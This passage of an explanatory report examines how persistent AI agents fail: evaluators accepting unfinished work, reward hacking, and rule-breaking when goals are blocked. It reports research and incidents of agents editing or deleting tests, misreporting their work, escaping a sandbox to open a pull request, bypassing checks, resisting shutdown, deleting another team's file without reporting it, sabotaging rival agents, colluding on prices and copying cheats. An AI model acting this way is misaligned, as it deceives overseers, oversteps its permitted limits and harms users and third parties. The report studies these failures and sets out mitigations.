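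An evaluator may also reject finished work. If all 200 tests pass but the agent writes only "Done", a strict evaluator will reject the result, and the agent will keep editing a module that already works. Nous Research tries to make Hermes's judge err toward rejection. The turn limit eventually ends a needless run, whereas nothing in the loop corrects the mistake of accepting unfinished work. If the condition is impossible to meet, even a correct evaluator will reject every result until something else stops the run.

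Finally, the agent may satisfy the condition without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. If it deletes the three date tests, the remaining 197 pass and "every test passes" is true. But the user wanted a module that works with the supplier's new functions, and used the tests as a convenient way to check that. A more careful evaluator might well return the same verdict, because the condition it was given has been met.

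### How a small error rate adds up

Persistence makes false successes more likely, because every extra turn is another chance for the evaluator to accept unfinished work. Suppose each turn has a probability *s* of finishing the task, and the evaluator accepts an unfinished result with probability *f*. "Finished" means finished as the user intended, so *f* covers both mistaken verdicts and reward hacks that the evaluator accepts.

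After any turn, the run ends in a real success with probability *s* and in a false one with probability (1 − *s*)*f*. Otherwise the loop starts another turn with the same odds. The share of stops that are real successes is therefore

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

The following figures are illustrative, not measurements. They assume *f* = 1%, an evaluator that correctly rejects unfinished work 99 times out of 100.

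| Chance that a turn truly finishes the task | Average turns before the run stops | Stops that are real successes |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 50% | 2 | 99% |
| 2% | 34 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 9% |
| 0% (impossible goal) | 100 | 0% |

The evaluator is equally accurate in every row. But when only 0.1% of results are finished, there are 999 unfinished results for every finished one, and an evaluator with a 1% error rate accepts about ten of them. As a rule of thumb, real successes outnumber false ones only while *s* is larger than *f*. Reported successes are therefore least reliable on very hard tasks, where people most need persistence.

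A turn limit doesn't change these shares, because it cuts off real and false successes in the same proportion, but it does reduce false successes when the goal is impossible. Under Hermes's default limit of 20 turns, an impossible goal would end in a false success 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰) and would otherwise pause, visibly unfinished. With no limit, it would end in a false success every time. Running more agents also adds chances for a false success. If 100 agents each spend one turn on an impossible goal, the probability that the evaluator accepts at least one result is 63%.

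The formula assumes that *s* and *f* stay constant, that turns are independent, that only the evaluator ends the run, and that it always recognizes a real success. The last assumption is optimistic. If the evaluator missed a fifth of real successes, the 67% in the table would fall to 62%.

Real runs break the other assumptions too, and the resulting errors can go in either direction. In the migration, *s* should rise as the agent converts more of the forty places, so the formula is too pessimistic. An evaluator that has rejected "the three failures look unrelated" will probably reject it again, so ten turns ending in that message aren't ten separate chances of acceptance. But in Claude Code the agent receives the evaluator's reason after each rejection, so it could gradually arrive at wording that the evaluator accepts, even if the code hasn't changed.

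A second check helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Two evaluators with independent 1% error rates would both accept an unfinished result 0.01% of the time. That would raise the share of real successes in the third row from 9% to 91%. Two models reading the same misleading summary would often make the same mistake, so a model and a test suite are a better combination.

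### Impossible tasks as a test for cheating

One way to measure reward hacking is to set *s* to zero, so that every accepted result is false. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this with programming tasks from two standard benchmarks by making the tests contradict the written description of the task. In one example, the correct answer under the description is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Other tasks kept the original test and added a contradictory one, so that no program could pass both without cheating. The agent's instructions were to follow the description and not to modify the tests.

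OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks drawn from real software projects when one test expected a wrong answer, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On self-contained programming problems where one test expected a wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%. Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, although they were told not to. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 cheated in more varied ways, including writing code to fit one particular test.

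Each run used one agent for at most 50 turns, and today's models are much newer than those tested, so the cheating rates are weak evidence about a team of agents that works for days in 2026. The comparisons between set-ups are more useful because they show which features of a loop encourage cheating.

When the agents could submit up to ten times and learn which tests had failed, their average success rate on the normal tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but their cheating rate on the contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38%. A persistent scaffold gives much the same feedback when it sends an agent back to work with the reason for the last rejection, and it often does so for far more than ten rounds.

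The wording of the prompt mattered much more. On the self-contained problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt just asked them to implement the function. A stricter prompt with instructions to stop and explain if they found a flawed test cut the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Every prompt had a line in capital letters forbidding changes to the tests, so a prohibition was clearly not enough by itself. On the larger tasks, the stricter prompt only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

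Zhong and colleagues had more success there when they let agents end the run by submitting a phrase that requested human help. GPT-5's cheating rate then fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but agents then did worse on the normal tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and preserved most of the honest performance, but agents could still cheat in the other ways.

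The researchers also had two Claude models check the records of the runs for cheating. These monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on the self-contained problems, but only 42–65% on the larger tasks. In one case the agent wrote code that contradicted the task and justified it as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation. An evaluator that missed cheats as often as the monitors did on the larger tasks would have an *f* of 35–58% whenever the agent cheated, far above the 1% assumed earlier. An ordinary goal evaluator could do even worse, because it hasn't been told to look for cheating.

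### Cheating by the models of 2026

Newer models still cheat, sometimes so often that their abilities are hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it accepted them as successes, as an evaluator that looked only at the final score would have done. METR considers none of these figures reliable.

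METR had seen similar behavior in other companies' models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agents routinely tried to cheat on METR's hardest tasks, "often in flagrant and elaborate ways that we believe humans would not consider", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. At least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*.

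*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AISI, reports cheating by every model examined in tests of hacking skill that set explicit limits on what the agent could attack. AISI found no clear link between a model's general ability and how often it tried to cheat, and attributes this to differences in training. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. This is a problem for designs like Codex's, in which the agent judges its own work. The agent may report success because it counts its shortcut as allowed.

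These tests all concerned agents working alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied 20,111 agents in networks of up to 256, where agents could see their teammates' submissions. In the first round, before any teammate's work was visible, 33% of the agents cheated when they learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. That rule is very close to "do not stop until every test passes". The rate rose steeply once agents had seen a teammate cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real incident in July 2026 in which agents worked together on ways to fool a benchmark's automated scorer.

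The most recent comparison of models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are the rates for nine of the 20 models, some of them as reported by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
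| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences near the top may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tampering with tests. In one scenario, an agent met its goal of freeing up space in a shared store by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

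The 0.8% comes from ordinary tasks, where an agent can usually succeed honestly, while GPT-5's 76% comes from ImpossibleBench, where an agent could pass only by cheating. The difference therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has nearly solved the problem. Gray Swan also measures single runs by individual agents, so its rates may not hold for a team or for an agent that has repeatedly failed the same check. The rates do suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal.

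Most of these rates depend on somebody noticing the cheating. NIST, the American standards institute, had people confirm every case of successful cheating in its review of agent tests, but warns that its tool may have missed some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. It also tests whether a warning in the prompt prevents shortcuts that the warning's author hadn't thought of. People writing completion conditions also have to guard against shortcuts they haven't thought of.

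The only evidence from agents in ordinary use is anecdotal. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents and used a model to sort them. The largest category is overeagerness, with 1,566 reports. The model labeled 217 complaints as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering, and some may have both labels. Nobody has verified the complaints or counted the runs that went well, so we can't use them to calculate how often these problems occur.

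### What a good completion condition contains

The person who writes the condition can prevent some of these errors. OpenAI's guide to Codex goals recommends defining six things. The original order, "migrate this module to the new interface; do not stop until every test passes", covers the first two in outline and omits the rest. A stronger version might read as follows:

| Part | What it defines | Version for the migration |
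| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Outcome | What should be true at the end | All forty places use the supplier's new functions, and all 200 tests pass |
| Verification | What will prove it | Run the full suite on the final version; show the output and a list of every changed file |
| Constraints | What must not get worse | Do not delete, skip or edit any test; keep the names, inputs and results of the public functions |
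| Boundaries | What the agent may use or change | Edit only this module, and leave the protected file alone |
| Iteration policy | How to choose the next step | After each attempt, note what failed, the likely cause and what to try next |
| Blocked stop | When to give up and report | If a test cannot pass within these limits, stop; report the attempts, the evidence and what you need |

Because the condition includes the number 200, an agent can no longer satisfy it by deleting three tests. The constraints would also have caught the subagent that removed the country input from a public function, because it would not have been allowed to edit the two tests it changed, and those tests would have failed.

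OpenAI illustrates the first three parts with a slow checkout page. The goal "Improve performance" gives Codex no way to determine when it has finished. A better goal is to bring the response time below 120 milliseconds for 95% of requests on a named benchmark, with the correctness tests still passing. An improvement from 180 to 135 milliseconds would not meet this goal, nor would a faster page that fails its tests. A goal can also be too narrow. "Fix the failing checkout test" may point the agent at the wrong code if the fault lies in a component the checkout depends on.

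The blocked stop has the best experimental support, since GPT-5 and o3 cheated far less in ImpossibleBench when they had an honest way to end the run. When a goal is impossible, any judgment that it has been met is wrong, so the agent can finish honestly only if the condition also allows it to "stop and report the obstacle". This option matters more under stricter constraints, because the agent is more likely to get stuck. For example, some of the 200 tests may imitate the supplier's old functions and need rewriting for the new ones. The stronger condition doesn't let the agent rewrite them, so it has to ask.

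Research often has no equivalent of a test suite. OpenAI had Codex try to reproduce a finance paper, *Deep Hedging*. The paper was published without its random seeds or trained models, so an exact reproduction was impossible. OpenAI instead set the goal as a report that separated what Codex had reproduced, what it had approximated, what was blocked and what remained uncertain. Codex could meet that goal without claiming an exact reproduction, but a person still has to judge whether it labeled each result correctly.

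Anthropic similarly recommends a measurable end state, a stated way of proving it and any constraints that matter. Nous Research adapted OpenAI's parts into a "completion contract" for Hermes, leaving out the iteration policy. With a contract, the judge should accept only concrete evidence such as test output. Hermes can also draft the contract from a one-line goal, and a user can add criteria while the agent is working. The three companies' guides don't report how much this reduces errors.

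### What the stronger condition still misses

A clause in the goal protects the migration only if the evaluator can check it. Claude Code's evaluator can't open files, so it can check "do not edit any test" only against the list of changed files that the agent displays. If the agent compiles that list by hand and omits a file, the evaluator won't detect the omission. A script that compares the test files with a saved copy is safer, and Hermes can run one as a gate before the judge decides.

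An agent can also obey every clause and still fit its code to the tests. It could call the supplier's new function in all forty places, then adjust the result so that the three date tests pass, without correcting the conversion for any other date. The test output and the list of changed files would look the same as for an honest repair. To tell them apart, someone would have to read the code or run tests that the agent hasn't seen.

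Even without cheating, the system can wrongly decide that the goal is met. Suppose the supplier's old function returned delivery dates in the customer's time zone and the new one uses the supplier's. Every test uses a customer in the supplier's country, so all 200 pass. The condition requires the public functions to return the same results as before, but neither the agent nor the evaluator has any output showing that they don't. The run ends as a success, and some customers abroad get the wrong delivery date.

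## What agents do when the goal is blocked

A good completion condition specifies when the agent should give up, but the agent still has to follow it. Suppose the last of the 200 tests in the migration can pass only if someone changes the protected file, which the user has said not to edit. The agent can rerun the test in case the failure was temporary. It can look for another permitted route, such as adding code inside the module that translates between the old and new functions. It can stop and report the obstacle, or it can edit the protected file. Unlike deleting the test, editing the file may produce exactly the result the user wanted, so it would pass a check that covers only the result.

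### How agents respond to an impasse

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added one of twelve obstacles to each of 102 programming tasks that agents could normally attempt, and gave eight models up to 80 steps. Some obstacles cleared after a retry or two. Six needed outside help, such as a folder of code that the agent had no permission to change. For those six, the researchers marked the step at which the agent had seen enough evidence to conclude that it couldn't solve the problem alone.

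On average, evidence that the goal was blocked appeared after about 7.5 steps, and the agents then made another 39 tool calls. Only 20% of runs ended within ten steps of the evidence, and 34% continued until they reached the limit. In 3.9% of runs, the agent tried to cross a boundary, for example by seeking access it hadn't been given or by disabling tests. That figure includes attempts that the environment refused.

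The number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to whether it will try to cross a boundary. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never reached the limit, yet it tried to cross a boundary in 4.1% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the limit in most of its runs but tried to cross a boundary in fewer than 1%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash often reached the limit and had the highest rate of attempts, at 18%.

### The pull request

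In July 2026, OpenAI described how one of its internal models got around a sandbox that blocked outside access. OpenAI was testing the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significantly better training method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions call for a pull request, a public proposal to change a project's code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then used it to open the pull request. Earlier models had given up on that step.

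The model could have completed OpenAI's task at any time by posting to Slack. The sandbox blocked only an extra step, which the model added by following the contest's instructions over OpenAI's. OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but that couldn't undo the disclosure, because other contestants had already seen the request, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The disclosure appears to have done little harm.

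In another case, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automated check blocked its first attempt, the model found a way around it. The model openly said it was doing this in its reasoning and its comments to the user, but that helps only if someone reads the comments in time.

OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like these. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further, added monitoring that follows a whole run, and gave users more control over long sessions, then restored limited internal access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. By 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring access, it had observed no further serious circumvention. OpenAI doesn't give the number of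 runs before or after the pause, so we can't calculate how common the behavior was or how much it fell.

This model may have kept going when earlier ones stopped because it made more attempts, because its training rewarded getting around obstacles, or because it treated finishing the task as more important than the limits on how to do it. All three explanations could be true.

### More attempts

The risk of a boundary crossing adds up over many attempts in the same way as the chance of success in a parallel search. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of crossing a boundary, the totals are:

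| Attempts | Chance of at least one crossing |
| :-- | :-- |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

If a model crosses a boundary in about one of every 1,000 attempts, a developer who tests 100 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The developer could then release the model, which would probably cross a boundary within its next 1,000 attempts. One agent could make that many attempts in a long run, or 100 agents could make ten each.

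Real attempts aren't independent. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, every detected attempt to cross a boundary came after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck. A test that ended each run at that point would have measured a rate of zero. If the chance of a crossing rises as permitted routes fail, short tests underestimate the risk of long runs by even more than the table suggests.

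The error can also go the other way. Suppose the 0.1% arises because one run in 1,000 starts with an agent that will cross a boundary at the first opportunity, while the agents in the other 999 never will. Letting a run continue for 1,000 attempts then leaves its risk at 0.1%. Long runs can therefore carry very different risks even when the average rate is the same.

The calculation also assumes a given number of attempts. OpenAI's earlier models could presumably have kept trying to get past the sandbox, but they stopped. We have to look at the model's training and instructions to explain that difference.

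### Rewards for getting round obstacles

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Suppose a fault makes a training task impossible to complete as intended, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds by exceeding the limits set for the agent. If the reward depends only on the result, training reinforces only that attempt. The other 99 attempts stay within the limits and earn no reward, even if some correctly report the fault.

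OpenAI found cases of agents getting around restrictions to complete a task when it investigated the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but its tools could not set the time. The agent searched its environment, gained more access than it was supposed to have, changed the time and received a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the stored original, copied it and was also rewarded.

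OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks but admits that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during one training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's later behavior. This caution is reasonable because OpenAI reports no comparison run without those rewards. It also doesn't say whether the model that opened the pull request learned the same way.

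A trained tendency can still depend heavily on how the model is set up. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold when it replaced the simpler prompts used to test research models with the scaffold and system prompt from its products. The prompt and scaffold changed together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one instruction.

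### The shutdown experiments

An instruction to finish a task rarely lists everything the agent must not do to finish it. In 2025, Palisade Research tested what models do when a shutdown would keep them from finishing. It gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and carried on in 88–95% of runs.

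Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when a clearer instruction told it to allow shutdowns even if they interrupted the task. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models were dealing with ambiguous instructions, not trying to preserve themselves. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority and explained how to allow it, resistance fell to zero in all three models they tested, even when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. The models also complied whenever the shutdown came after they had finished the problems. In a small independent replication published by BlueDot, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted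 in about 15% of 100 runs under Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 under instructions like DeepMind's. Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, thirty times the rate used in the table above.

Thorstad argues that Palisade's experiments provide little reason to expect agents to resist shutdown in a catastrophe. They used a single task in which continuing did no serious harm, and most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from one model. This criticism of the larger claim seems right, but an agent can be hard to stop without having a desire to survive. In the original experiment, an ordinary instruction to finish some math problems was enough to lead some agents to resist shutdown.

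DeepMind's remedy works if the person writing the instructions foresees the conflict. "Do not stop until every test passes" gives no guidance on shutdowns, sandboxes or other people's files, and a user can't list every limit in advance. These models could follow a clear priority when the instructions stated one, but this doesn't show that they would infer the right one otherwise.

Later models resist shutdown less often, at least in a different test. For *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of programming work and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. The agents could check whether a request came from a trusted operator. They failed to comply in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of cases in three sets of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate in any set, at 11.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in every set.

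Some of the remaining refusals seem to come from persistence. When a model sorted the agents' stated reasons, 12–26% of non-compliant responses, depending on the set, put the task first. Kimi K3 was told to stop because its token budget was nearly used up, and it took this as a reason to "quickly apply the fix". Other agents doubted that the request was genuine. When Fable 5 had no way to check this, its non-compliance on one set rose from 0% to 23%. A refusal to stop can therefore be a sensible precaution against a forged request. Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish an agent's real motivation.

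### What happens when only the directive changes

The shutdown experiments varied the instructions about shutdown. To measure the effect of a persistence directive, researchers have to vary only that directive. A team at the Korean company NAVER has done this twice.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, wrote three office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to release a new version of some software, but the manager hadn't approved the release. In some runs, the agent could stop without finishing. In others, the task ended with an instruction not to stop until it was fully done, and the scaffold sent the agent back to work up to six times. These changes raised the share of runs in which agents broke the rule from 29% to 58% across four models, and from 0% to 27% for the one commercial model.

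The second experiment, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), used 97 scenarios and 12 open models. In the runs without persistence, it removed the scaffold's own instructions to keep working, which the first experiment had left in place. The researchers put each rule either in an internal document or in the user's order.

| Experiment | Where the agent found the rule | Violations without the directive | Violations with it |
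| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Three tasks, four models | Document | 29.2% | 58.3% |
| 97 scenarios, twelve models | Document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| 97 scenarios, twelve models | User's order | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The averages hide large differences. With the directive, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b violated 90% of the rules in documents, and GLM 5.3 violated 1%.

Agents mostly broke the document rules knowingly. In 98% of those violations under the directive, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it began using the work tools. In a sample that another model reviewed, 89% of the agents had written the rule in their reasoning before breaking it. They usually gave the user's goal as the reason for overriding it. This supports the idea that agents rank finishing the task above limits that the user hasn't mentioned. Agents break a limit much less often when the user mentions it, but the directive still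 nearly doubled the rate at which they broke such limits.

The directive's wording has an effect beyond that of an extra turn. Half of the violations that occurred only with the directive came before the scaffold had sent the agent back to work at all. Violations also barely changed when the scaffold responded to each stop with an automated notice that didn't tell the agent to continue. More attempts could still explain part of the rise in violations, because the median number of tool calls per run went from 22 to 41 with the full directive.

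*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) similarly reports that agents under time pressure came to treat a firm rule as negotiable when their goal was blocked. In the same situation, agents without time pressure refused to break the rule and reported that no permitted option existed.

The pull request fits this pattern only in part, because the user had set the limit and a document gave the instruction to do more. If the model had given priority to the user's words, it would have stayed on Slack. A preference for the result that looked most complete would explain the behavior better, but OpenAI hasn't tested that. Both NAVER experiments created persistence through prompts and a scaffold, so they also don't show how much training a model for long tasks adds to its persistence.

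The agents did not reliably report their own violations. Lee and colleagues found that, in the reviewed sample, the six models with the most violations each disclosed them in only one to nine of about twenty runs. In 12 of 20 runs, Google's Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had followed the rule.

Agents break the rule less often when a user questions them during the run than when the user waits for the report. In the first experiment, Lee and colleagues had scripted users reply at each step. With three open models under the directive, agents left alone broke the rule in 69% of runs. The rate was similar, at 65%, when the user told the agent to carry on because they trusted it. When the user asked "are you confident in what you just did? Why?", it fell to 42%, close to the 39% without the directive. Questioning the agent at each step takes up much of the time that an unattended agent is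 supposed to save. Telling agents to note the basis for each decision needs no user, and it cut violations from 51% to 35% in the three models tested, though one of them wrote the notes and broke the rules just as often.

### The case for persistence

The model that opened the pull request had also solved a problem that mathematicians had worked on for almost 80 years. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that the model had disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed positive δ and infinitely many values of *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, which uses advanced number theory that few had expected to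 matter for this question. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the announcement "shook the mathematical world".

When the usual methods fail, an agent cannot tell at first whether the problem is very hard or impossible. If it always gave up at that point, it would give up on every problem of this kind, including those it could solve. Persistence can be valuable in mathematics, where another attempt uses only time and tokens because no line of argument is off limits. But it can be dangerous when a sandbox blocks the agent, because the next thing the agent tries may affect someone else's system.

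Persistence also helps with ordinary work. OpenAI reported in its guide for GPT-4.1 that a set of reminders, including one to keep going until the task was resolved, improved an internal programming score by close to 20%. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents also failed by giving up too soon, handing a task back because of a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

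Persistent agents can still have a way to hand a problem to a person. Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool for reporting obstacles to a person and told them when to use it. Under the six obstacles that needed outside help, the share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34% to 6.7%, and the share with boundary attempts fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The agents could already end a run honestly by marking their work as unverified, so formal permission to ask for help made a difference that being able to stop had not. In ImpossibleBench, a similar option had greatly reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3.

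The tool had a small drawback. Ten runs failed after the agent asked for help when a retry would have worked. The tool also did little for models that rarely used it, such as Qwen3-Coder-30B, which used it in only 20% of the runs that needed it. The researchers then had the scaffold detect signs that the agent was stuck and remind it to review what it could still do. On a separate set of tasks, this raised the share of blocked runs in which Qwen asked for help from 16% to 43%. Each request led to the removal of the obstacle, so the agent could continue, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

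When the agents asked for help, they almost always named the obstacle and the help they needed, but 36% of their reports didn't fully describe their progress or what they had tested. In the migration, a good report would be one where the agent named the protected file and the test that depends on it, listed the places already converted, and said that the other 199 tests pass. The user could then decide whether to allow the edit without repeating the agent's work.

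## How agents influence one another, and the Hugging Face incident

Other agents can also help a stuck agent by giving it a method, showing it an example to copy or telling it what to do, without going through a person. In an agent tree, the orchestrator controls much of this communication, but most of the evidence on how agents affect one another comes from groups of peers, in which no agent created the others.

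### Cooperation and conflict among equals

Anthropic studied such groups in a series of experiments in 2026. Sharing information worked best when the agents didn't depend on one another's work. In one test, 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview, with a shared forum and identical instructions, looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned one part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about ten flaws per million tokens and the separate agents about three, but roughly half of the group's finds were outside the core code that the separate agents were assigned. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the separate agents found nine that the group missed.

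Building something together was harder. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours on a text-based fantasy game. In the largest groups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both merged most of its changes and worked on files that other agents had written. Assigning roles or naming one agent chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

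Agents running on the same model also tend to make the same choices, which reduces the benefit of parallel search. In one early test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the project the same name. In another, agents competing for a system's limited capacity all sent requests at a very high rate, and in one run the system accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

Similar choices can also help agents cooperate in ways that harm others. Anthropic set up a market in which three to eight agents sold goods, each told to maximize its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched one another's public prices to the penny when they didn't.

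Discussion often failed to bring out what individual agents knew. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. All four knew the facts that favored the wrong option, but each decisive fact was known to only one agent. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Telling agents to trust one another more might help here, but it would hurt in another of Anthropic's tests, where one of four sources lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

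The worst behavior occurred when agents had incompatible goals. Anthropic told three copies of a model to migrate the same server software, each to a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began sabotaging them. Agents disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and disguised their own code as a rival's.

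How these conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. Over 120 runs per model, 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Mythos was the stronger model, but in some runs a Mythos agent locked the others out before making peace.

A truce could also leave users without what they had asked for. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their instructions. One agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favor its language, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

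### How cheating spreads

An agent can influence others without trying to, by leaving its work where they can read it. In Vaid's experiments, agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems with one faulty test each, under instructions not to cheat. A third cheated before seeing anyone else's work. A shared record showed agents their teammates' code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

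The gap between those figures probably overstates the effect of the example, because the teams built up these records themselves. A problem that was easy to cheat on would have led to both more cheats in the record and more cheating by the agents that read it. Vaid avoided this in other experiments by planting the record. One planted cheat, labeled as accepted, raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

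An accepted cheat could spread because it looks like permission or because it shows how to pass, and Vaid found evidence for both. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't told this. But a cheat left in the record still shows later agents how to pass, even if it has been rejected. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

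Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early enough. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record didn't say whether the cheat was accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they received no warning, 12 if they received one, and 2 if they received two. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents ignored a warning if the record had labeled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

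The habit could carry over to a new problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. This somewhat supports giving each attempt a new context, as the Ralph loop does.

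Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbors. When honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the networks then moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

About 80% of the agents in these experiments ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The good result for Claude may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

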